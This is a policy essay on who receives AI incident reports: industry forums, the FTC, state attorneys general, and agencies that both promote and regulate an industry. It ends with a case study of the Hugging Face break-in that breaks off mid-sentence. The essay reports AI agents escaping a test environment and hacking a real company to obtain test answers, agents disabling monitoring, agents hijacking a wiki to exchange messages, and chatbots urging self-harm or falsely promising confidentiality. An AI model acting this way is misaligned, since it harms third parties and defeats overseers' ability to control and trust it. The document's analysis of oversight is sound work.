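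This channel is useful for fixing models but cannot replace a report to the government, because rival companies cannot investigate a suspicious user, warn hospitals or make one another withdraw a model. Neither the forum nor the White House accord covers every large developer. The forum's pilot included Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, which signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it.

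FMF says it is exploring how to share information with governments, and warns that companies will share less if taking part means they are legally required to report. This is a real risk, but it would be odd if a company could tell five competitors about a weapons risk without having to tell the authorities. Legislators could solve this by requiring companies to report such a finding whether or not they have shared it. Industry may get a larger role, since Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

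### What secrecy costs

If only cleared officials see a report, outsiders cannot tell whether the government restricted the model, accepted the company's assurances or lost it. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent AI break-ins from independent researchers, companies and government evaluators rather than from reporting schemes. Dangerous capabilities are harder for outsiders to notice than break-ins, because they have no victims until someone uses them.

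National security bodies also tend to keep more secret than they need to. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but still had not released it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy. There are good reasons to hide test questions about weapons, but few to hide the rules companies are supposed to follow.

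A defence or intelligence body may have its own uses for what it learns from incident reports. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can exploit them, and a military that buys AI models could be tempted to study a dangerous capability before asking the developer to remove it.

If a report about weapons-related capabilities is classified, civilian regulators may never hear of the problem. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives useful advice on obtaining dangerous biological materials. Suppliers could screen orders more carefully and public health laboratories could watch for unusual cases, but neither can act on a classified report. A state office such as Cal OES might keep receiving the developer's routine risk summaries without knowing that federal officials had found something worse.

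This drawback can largely be avoided. The receiving body could send civilian regulators a notice without technical details, for example that a developer has restricted a model while experts review its biological risks. Cleared members of Congress could see the full file. The body could also publish how many findings it received each year, how many led to changes and how long the changes took. If there were only one or two findings, the count might reveal which company was involved, so the body could delay publishing it by a year.

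## What can consumer protection agencies and attorneys general do?

Few AI laws name a consumer protection agency or an attorney general to receive incident reports. These offices hear about AI incidents anyway, and they can sue companies over harm their products do to people. They are better suited than most other bodies to handle harm that chatbots do to their users. But they usually learn of an incident late, and they can act only if it falls under laws written mainly to deal with dishonest sellers.

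### How incidents reach them

Anyone can file a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or with a state attorney general. The FTC pools complaints in a database, Consumer Sentinel, that other law enforcement agencies can search. In 2021 it received 5.7 million reports, about 1.43 million of them on identity theft, according to Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024). Most of the rest concerned fraud, such as fake sweepstakes. With so many reports, a complaint about a chatbot could easily go unread.

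Officials also learn about incidents from the news. On 26 September 2026, Axios revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of which the public had not heard about. The article gave officials information that no law required the companies to report. Two days later, Florida's attorney general cited it when he asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026).

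Private lawsuits are a third source. In 2024 a family sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. Several states then began to investigate the company (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The lawsuit gave them a detailed account of one case, but only after the boy had died.

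### Unfair or deceptive

The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

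AI systems can easily make deceptive statements. When two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) takes this exchange from a court filing by 40 attorneys general. The company kept users' chats and later put them up for sale. A chatbot that encourages a child to hurt himself is better treated as an unfair practice than a deceptive one, because the injury is grave and the child can hardly be expected to avoid it.

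An agency can demand documents and testimony before it sues. Many cases end in a settlement, which may change a company's conduct more than a fine would. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance, and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had built from them.

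The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It has to obtain an order, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. State attorneys general can often seek penalties without a prior order. California's unfair competition law, for instance, allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 10,000 misled users as one violation, the penalty could reach $25 million.

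Consumer law fits other incidents badly. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, it did not obviously mislead or injure any of OpenAI's customers. But if a company had advertised that its agents could not leave their test environments, an escape would be evidence of deception. Walker reports that one public interest law group has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, arguing instead that the company knowingly used an unfair business practice that threatened the public. If courts accept this argument, consumer law could cover many more control incidents, including some that have not yet injured a customer.

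### The FTC's two inquiries

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they measured their companion chatbots' harm to children, made money from users' engagement and enforced age limits. The FTC can order such a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. About seven weeks later Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. The FTC does not seem to have published its findings yet. Its earlier study of social media companies took almost four years, so this kind of inquiry is a slow way to learn about a dangerous product.

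The 2026 investigation is more adversarial. The FTC began it in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and confirmed it publicly on 30 September. Two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

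The FTC demanded the documents under its ordinary power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it needed no AI law. That power may also explain why the demands covered both marketing and incident records, since an investigator who has both can compare what a company told customers with what its engineers knew. The companies also had no reporting threshold to argue about. In this respect, a subpoena is more powerful than incident reporting under SB 53, which lets the developer decide whether an event qualifies.

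On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. By early December the FTC had apparently not brought a case against either company.

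### Character.AI and the attorneys general

The states' dispute with Character.AI has gone further, but it has not produced a judgment on the company's chatbots. Kentucky sued the company over child safety. In a filing on 8 October 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that the chatbots had sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves, as Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The company filed for bankruptcy four days later, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

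The company behind Character AI wanted to sell the app along with users' conversations. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the company's new limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. At the states' urging, the court then ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to advise it on privacy (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). The states later objected to the sale, which covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered by minors (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

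The company chose a buyer in early December. Its statement *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says no accounts or data of under-18 users will go to the buyer. The states' objections probably contributed to this exclusion. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

This is a gain for children's privacy, and the attorneys general got it within two months, without an AI law. But it concerns what happens to the conversations, whereas the investigation began because of what the chatbots had said in them. Private lawsuits got further on what the chatbots said. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) notes that the company settled several of them earlier in 2026. Kentucky can generally continue its suit during the bankruptcy, but it would have to wait alongside other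 creditors to collect any penalty, and the threat of fines has little effect on a company that has already run out of money.

On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users are better than those of many competitors, and that policies should apply to the whole industry. Florida had already sued in June, and California has also sued.

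The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). A safeguard imposed by one state's court could change the product everywhere, since OpenAI would probably not want to maintain a separate ChatGPT for that state. The states have in mind the precedent of Meta, which agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, as Levy (2026) points out in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. A large group of attorneys general began that litigation in 2023, so these states may also wait years for a result.

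### What data breach laws achieved

The best evidence on reporting to attorneys general comes from data breaches. By 2018 every state required companies to tell customers when someone had stolen their data, but only some also required them to tell the attorney general or another regulator. Kesari used these differences, and the different dates on which states changed their laws, to estimate how each provision affected the rate of identity theft reports to the FTC.

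Kesari used a method called synthetic control because identity theft was rising anyway, so simply comparing reports before and after a law would have been misleading. For each state that adopted a provision, the method builds a weighted mixture of other states whose earlier reports followed nearly the same course. The mixture provides an estimate of what would have happened without the law. For example, if a state and its mixture both had 100 reports per 100,000 people before the law, and afterwards the mixture rose to 120 and the state only to 108, the estimated effect of the law would be a 10% reduction, even though reports in the state rose, because 108 is 10% less than 120. Kesari repeated this for states that changed their laws in different years and combined the results.

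| Provision | Estimated change in complaints |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify a state regulator, usually the attorney general | 10.1% fewer |
| Companies must also report breaches of encrypted data | 13.1% fewer |
| Companies must notify customers, or customers can sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must report even breaches they consider low-risk | About 5% more |

The second row shows the effect of closing the loophole that had let companies stay silent when thieves took encrypted data along with the key. Kesari's summary rounds the first two effects to about 10%. The last row is relevant to anyone who wants a very low reporting threshold, although it may partly reflect customers who received a warning, checked their accounts and complained about thefts they would otherwise have missed. The study counts complaints, which are only a rough measure of crime.

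Other studies that Kesari discusses found less benefit. One estimated that breach laws as a whole reduced identity theft reports by about 6%, and another found that they did not reduce the number of breaches. These findings are compatible with Kesari's if the laws mostly help after a breach, and he concludes that the provisions with the largest effects are those that help customers limit the damage. An attorney general can order a company to protect the people affected, and a customer who hears in time can freeze their credit record before a thief opens an account.

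Notice may help less with AI incidents than with data breaches. Identity theft often appears months after a breach, so people who are warned have time to freeze their credit. A person already harmed by a chatbot may have no equivalent protection. Prompt notice could still protect other users, but only if someone then changed the model, and companies know much more about securing databases than about making chatbots reliably safe.

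Researchers also could not easily repeat the study for frontier AI. Kesari needed states without the law to compare with states that had it. A handful of developers sell the same models in all 50 states, so if a law in New York made a developer more careful, users in Texas would benefit too and the comparison would show no effect. His result makes it plausible that an attorney general's involvement would help with AI incidents, but it gives no basis for expecting a 10% effect.

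### Would a company confide in someone who can sue it?

The main objection to sending reports to these offices is that companies will disclose less. This is the conflict between learning and accountability that Wei and Heim describe. Events in 2026 gave companies' lawyers more reason for concern. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July and faced a lawsuit over it by the end of September. The FTC's subpoenas ask for records of security incidents, so an honest internal account of what went wrong can reach the people preparing a case.

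These offices are also political. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and a lawsuit against a famous AI company makes a good campaign issue. According to Walker, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has suggested that AI firms are trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. A developer might reasonably wonder whether he would believe its report of a frightening near miss.

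Companies have also kept quiet when no one was likely to sue them. The tens of thousands of potential incidents that Axios reported included some that companies had not disclosed, although they could have told an AI safety institute that has no power to punish anyone. A company may reasonably want to check a potential incident before reporting it. Even so, companies are barely candid now, so it is hard to argue that involving attorneys general would make them much less so.

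How much they would deter depends on the alternative to reporting. A company that thought only of money would report if

cost of reporting < chance that others find out × cost of having hidden the incident

If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover an incident, and the penalty for hiding it is $1 million (the most that California's SB 53 allows for a violation), hiding it has an expected cost of $200,000. A candid report that led to even one serious lawsuit would cost more. Companies also care about their reputations and their employees' consciences, but a legislature that sends reports to a prosecutor needs a higher penalty for silence. In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle a multistate investigation of a data breach that it had concealed for about a year. With a penalty that large, the same 20% chance of discovery would raise the expected cost of silence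 to almost $30 million.

Legislators can also reduce the legal risk of reporting. They could bar attorneys general from using the report itself as evidence, while letting them sue over the same incident using other evidence. A company could still be held responsible for a death, but its engineers could write plainly about the cause. The protection would have to cover private lawsuits as well, because OpenAI already faces dozens of them, and a promise from the attorney general would not stop the families' lawyers from asking for the report.

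## Can the body that promotes AI also police it?

A government body can do both jobs, but history suggests that the people who receive bad news about an industry should not answer to the people responsible for its growth. An agency that has promised ministers new jobs, data centres or exports may be reluctant to ask for incident reports, publish them, or restrict a product it has been praising. Even without corruption, officials who spend their days helping a company may come to share its view that a problem is minor.

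Several governments have learned from nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil that it is risky for one agency to both promote and police an industry. Each of their agencies had both roles and missed serious warnings, though it is harder to prove that the combination caused the failures. Some kept missing warnings after a reform.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made nuclear weapons, encouraged commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisory committee of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), the AEC's chairman let slip to Congress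 that he planned to attend the groundbreaking while the AEC was still considering the permit. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the experts' report, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC only if the committee kept it confidential. The AEC then granted the permit by three votes to one.

Harold Vance, one of the commissioners, explicitly linked the AEC's roles as promoter and regulator. He said the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but that waiting "might delay a very important program". The permit did require the company to resolve the safety doubts before operating the reactor. In 1966 some of the fuel melted after loose metal blocked the coolant, though nobody was hurt.

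Congress first tried to fix the problem without splitting the AEC. In 1957 it required the AEC to publish the advisory committee's reports on licences and to hold public hearings on every reactor application. Congressional staff had considered creating separate agencies but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. In 1961 the AEC separated its regulatory staff from its other staff, but the same commissioners still supervised both.

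In 1971 tests raised doubts about the emergency cooling systems that are supposed to stop a reactor core from melting. The AEC rushed out interim rules. Walker and Wellock, who worked for the agency that later took over the AEC's safety role, conclude that the AEC did this to protect public confidence and avoid licensing delays, when it should have taken time to evaluate the problem. Public hearings then exposed disagreement among the AEC's experts.

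By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over safety in January 1975, and another new agency took over research and development. President Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo, partly to speed up the licensing of nuclear plants, so safety was not the only motive.

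The split gave the safety regulators the final say, but it did not make them good at learning from reports. In March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused about half of a reactor core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The NRC set up an office to review reports from operating plants only after the accident. An independent AI agency could easily repeat this mistake if it hired lawyers and inspectors but nobody to compare incidents.

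### The FAA's missing word

On 11 May 1996 a fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA had begun a 120-day review of the airline in February because it was growing very fast and had had four safety incidents in two months, FlightGlobal reported. Yet three days after the crash the FAA's head, David Hinson, told a Senate committee that low-cost airlines such as ValuJet were no less safe than the major carriers.

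The FAA grounded ValuJet on 17 June. According to Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996), inspections before and after the crash showed that the airline had repeatedly flown planes with broken or badly installed equipment. The NTSB later found that the FAA had not adequately monitored ValuJet's maintenance or responded to earlier fires involving oxygen generators, the devices that burned on Flight 592.

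At the time, the FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Hinson's reassurance sounds promotional, but a regulator with no duty to promote aviation might also defend an airline it had allowed to fly. The evidence that the double role caused the failure is therefore weaker than in the AEC's case.

Congress changed the law anyway, and the U.S. Congress' *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* (1996) has a section called "Elimination of dual mandate". One senator claimed that it would settle the question "once and for all", according to the Congressional Record. But the negotiators' report on the final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996), explains that they made safety the FAA's highest priority without intending to change its organisation or functions. They wanted to address "any public perceptions" of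 a conflict. They removed some of the language about promotion, but the FAA kept a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

The FAA stayed close to the aviation industry. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators criticised the FAA for leaving too much of the aircraft's safety approval to Boeing employees. To change how an agency that promotes an industry behaves, a legislature has to change who makes the decisions, because rewording the law alone will probably do little.

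Another section of the 1996 law is more useful for designing incident reporting. It allows the FAA to withhold voluntarily submitted safety information if publishing it would discourage people from submitting it.

### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the US seabed to oil companies, collected about $13 billion a year from them, and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

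Reporters soon found warnings that MMS had ignored. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) describes how MMS accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the Gulf's animals and did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout. Six years earlier, a consultant had reported that the device meant to stop a blowout might not work in deep water, but MMS did not require changes. The president's commission on the spill concluded that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

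A month after the explosion, the interior secretary ordered MMS split into three bodies, for leasing, safety and revenue. The split took almost a year and a half. Carrigan, in *Reform in Real Time*, doubts that it achieved much, because staff in the new bodies kept working together much as before.

Carrigan also thinks the spill interrupted a long shift in what voters and politicians wanted. From 1982 to 1995, Congress held 22 hearings with MMS witnesses that dealt substantially with regulation. From 1996 to 2009 it held one. By that account, MMS neglected safety partly because hardly anyone in Washington was asking about it. Interest revived after the spill, but by 2012 hearings had largely returned to their earlier pattern. Even an AI regulator with full legal independence could meet the same indifference if ministers and voters mainly wanted faster growth.

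After the spill, the government changed safety rules as well as splitting up MMS. It required independent experts to audit well designs, and it made companies write plans for identifying hazards, a rule that MMS had been considering since 2006. These requirements would probably have improved safety even without the split.

### Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy and industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The ministry's handling of one report from 2000 shows what can go wrong when the body that receives incident reports also promotes the industry. An inspector who had worked at the Fukushima Daiichi plant told officials that its owner, TEPCO, had hidden damage to a reactor. Officials gave his name to TEPCO, and the public did not learn about the falsified records until 2002.

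On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made. It found that the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its power. It also described regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee.

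In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. The law restricted its staff from moving back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart application for the first time, because an active fault might lie under the reactor at the Tsuruga plant. Separation probably helped, but Japan had also adopted much stricter safety standards, and after Fukushima no regulator could have approved reactors as easily as before.

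### How today's AI bodies compare

Three of the bodies that receive or may receive AI incident reports sit close to officials whose job is to help the AI industry grow.

| Body | Its safety work | Promotion by the same organisation |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US testing centre, in the Commerce Department | Tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | The department promotes exports of American AI |
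| UK AI Security Institute, in the technology ministry | Studies and tests for serious risks | The ministry is trying to attract AI companies and speed up the use of AI |
| EU AI Office, in the Commission's digital department | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models | The Office also supports AI research and its use by European businesses |

The official mission of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is to "promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness". Since its reorganisation in 2025, CAISI's tasks have included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Even so, NIST has long been a popular choice to receive incident reports. Wei and Heim list bills from 2024 that proposed creating or exploring voluntary AI incident reporting at NIST.

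The conflict would be greater under the FRONTIER Act, which would give Commerce both mandatory reports and the power to suspend a model. Suppose a developer reports that its newest model has escaped from a test in the same week that the secretary is abroad selling that company's AI to a foreign government. The secretary would have to decide whether to suspend a product he was promoting. As a partial safeguard, state attorneys general who opted in would also see the report and could ask how it was handled.

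The Commerce Department can be tough on AI companies, as Anthropic found with the 2026 export controls. That shows the department will restrict a company when the White House wants it to, but not that it would act on an incident report the White House would rather ignore. Moving CAISI's leaders to the White House, as officials planned in October, would not remove the conflict between promoting AI and policing it, because the president's advisers also want American companies to win the AI race.

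The risk with the British institute is that ministers delay or soften what it publishes. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot go easy on companies as a regulator might. In February 2025 the technology ministry announced the institute's new name along with an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The ministry was therefore seeking Anthropic's help while testing its models. The institute still published a frank account of the July 2026 attack by an agent using an Anthropic model. This is encouraging, although outsiders already knew about the attack and could have described it themselves.

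The EU's AI Office does both jobs. Some of its units enforce the AI Act and others support AI innovation, while the Commission as a whole hopes to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. The comparison with the AEC is imperfect because most of the companies with the most capable models are American, so European officials have less reason to protect them. A serious incident at a European developer, such as the French company Mistral, would be a harder test. American companies could also complain that the Office was punishing them to help their European competitors, and its promotional work would make the complaint harder to dismiss.

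The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists, similar to the AEC's advisory committee, that can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous general-purpose model. The Office must then decide what to do, but the Act does not require it to publish the alert. In 1957, Congress required the AEC to publish its committee's reports.

### The case against a complete split

The agency that promotes a technology often knows more about it than anyone else in government. The Atomic Energy Commission's research programme produced the tests that cast doubt on emergency cooling in reactors, and scientists at its laboratories shared some of the critics' concerns. A government that moved its few AI experts to a new agency might leave both the old and the new one short of staff, as people worried in the 1950s about nuclear power. Companies may also talk more freely to officials who help them.

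A separate regulator can be politically isolated. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, including what they call its "near-death experience" in the 1990s. Half a century after the split, politicians were again pressing the NRC to help the industry expand. In 2024 Congress told it to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, and in 2025 President Trump ordered further reforms.

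Dividing offices can also recreate older problems. The government created MMS in 1982 because two agencies had shared oversight of offshore oil, which led to neglect, duplicated work and turf wars. A separate regulator can be captured too, especially if its staff hope to work for the industry later. Brian's *Examination of The Department of the Interior's Oversight of Offshore Oil Drilling*, a watchdog group's testimony to Congress, lists directors who moved to the industry's trade association among its complaints about MMS. Splitting an agency does not stop people from changing jobs, so governments also need rules on when officials may join the companies they oversaw.

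The oil-spill commission recommended a middle way, a new safety agency within the Interior Department but completely separate from the division that leased the seabed, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. This could work for AI if the officials who read incident reports could act on them without approval from colleagues who promote AI. The AEC's internal separation in 1961 failed this test because the commissioners still ran both sides.

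A law could give the head of the incident office a fixed term, so that a minister could not easily dismiss them over an embarrassing finding. It could also set a deadline for publishing a summary of each serious incident, without trade secrets or technical details that attackers could use. It could require a minister who wanted to delay publication to send written reasons to a legislative committee. These rules would cost much less than a new agency, and a government could apply them to an existing AI institute before it receives its first mandatory report.

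## Who was told when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face published a notice about the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

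OpenAI notified the European Union. It did not have to notify Cal OES, and no federal law clearly required it to notify anyone in Washington. California's attorney general, who has pursued the matter further than any other official, had no incident report to work from.

| Body | Did OpenAI have to tell it? | How it learned | Powers over OpenAI | Action by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | No, according to state officials | No public record of a report | Almost none | None made public |
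| EU AI Office | Probably, though lawyers disagree | From OpenAI, apparently before 21 July | Since 2 August, can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines | Requests for information by 9 October |
| California's attorney general | No | "Engaged" from the start, by his own account | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Subpoena on 30 September, lawsuit on 16 November |
| Coalition of 15 states | No | Probably from the public disclosures | Subpoenas and lawsuits under each state's laws | Joint demand for answers in August |
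| Federal Trade Commission | No | Was already investigating when OpenAI disclosed the break-in | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Subpoena in October |
| White House | No | No public record of an earlier notice | Few that specifically concern incidents | Meeting with developers on 4 August, accord in September |

### Why the break-in fell below California's threshold

State officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the agents hurt nobody. They accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, which is bad for those customers but not catastrophic.

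The fourth kind concerns a model that deceives its developer. An incident must meet all three parts of the law's definition. The table summarises how Arnold and Llerena apply them to the break-in, using what the public knew in July.

| Part of the test | Reason to think the break-in met it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers in its test | They may just have used every available means, and nobody outside knew whether they had hidden what they did |
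| This happens "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, and did not plan an attack on a real company | It happened during an evaluation |
| It "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | The agents broke into a real company without instructions | The damage was limited, and most improvements in AI also raise the possible consequences of a failure |

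The last part is the hardest to meet. The first is also open to dispute because, for the test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. But OpenAI was still relying on the closed test environment, which the agents escaped. The essay *The Courtesy Regime* (harmoniousdiscourse, 2026) is therefore only partly right to argue that the agents did not evade an active safeguard.

Later evidence has strengthened the case for deception. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If the July agents did something similar, the first part would be easier to satisfy. But a company must report within 15 days of discovery, and it can take months to establish whether a model was deceiving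 anyone. Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 makes companies settle such questions before they report, when reports are meant to help settle them.

A mandatory report might not have added much, because California's SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description, and OpenAI published more than that on 21 July. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way, so a similar break-in after their laws take effect in January 2027 could fall below the reporting threshold in all three states.

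### What the notice to Brussels led to

On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI met that deadline if it first connected its test with the break-in after reading Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, and wrote to the Commission before making its own announcement. The official described informal contact, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI sent a formal incident report.

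At the time, the AI Office could not force OpenAI to tell it more. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, 12 days after the announcement, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, as Euronews first reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the requests cover security (including whether models run in environments they cannot escape), external evaluation, and how companies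 monitor the use of their models.

The Office could therefore ask several developers the same questions. However, it sent these requests about two months after it gained the power to send them, and it has not announced any findings or penalties.

OpenAI could still argue that the EU's rules did not apply. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, a point Küsters also raises in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but legislators probably had planned trials in mind when they wrote that exception. Legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible reason is that the agents ran on two models, one of which was already public. A developer testing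 only an unreleased model would have a better claim to the exemption.

Two other incidents show how much the EU's rules leave to the developer. In September a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a site that distributes code, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI did file a formal report about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki in the spring and using it to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when that report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

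### How the attorney general acted without a report

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. He already had some influence over OpenAI because he was among the officials who cleared its restructuring in 2025, under a binding agreement that requires the company to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model.

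Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

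According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The investigation uncovered that total, which no reporting scheme had collected. Developers do not have to report a loss of control to Cal OES if nobody was hurt.

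On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint says that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It makes two main claims:

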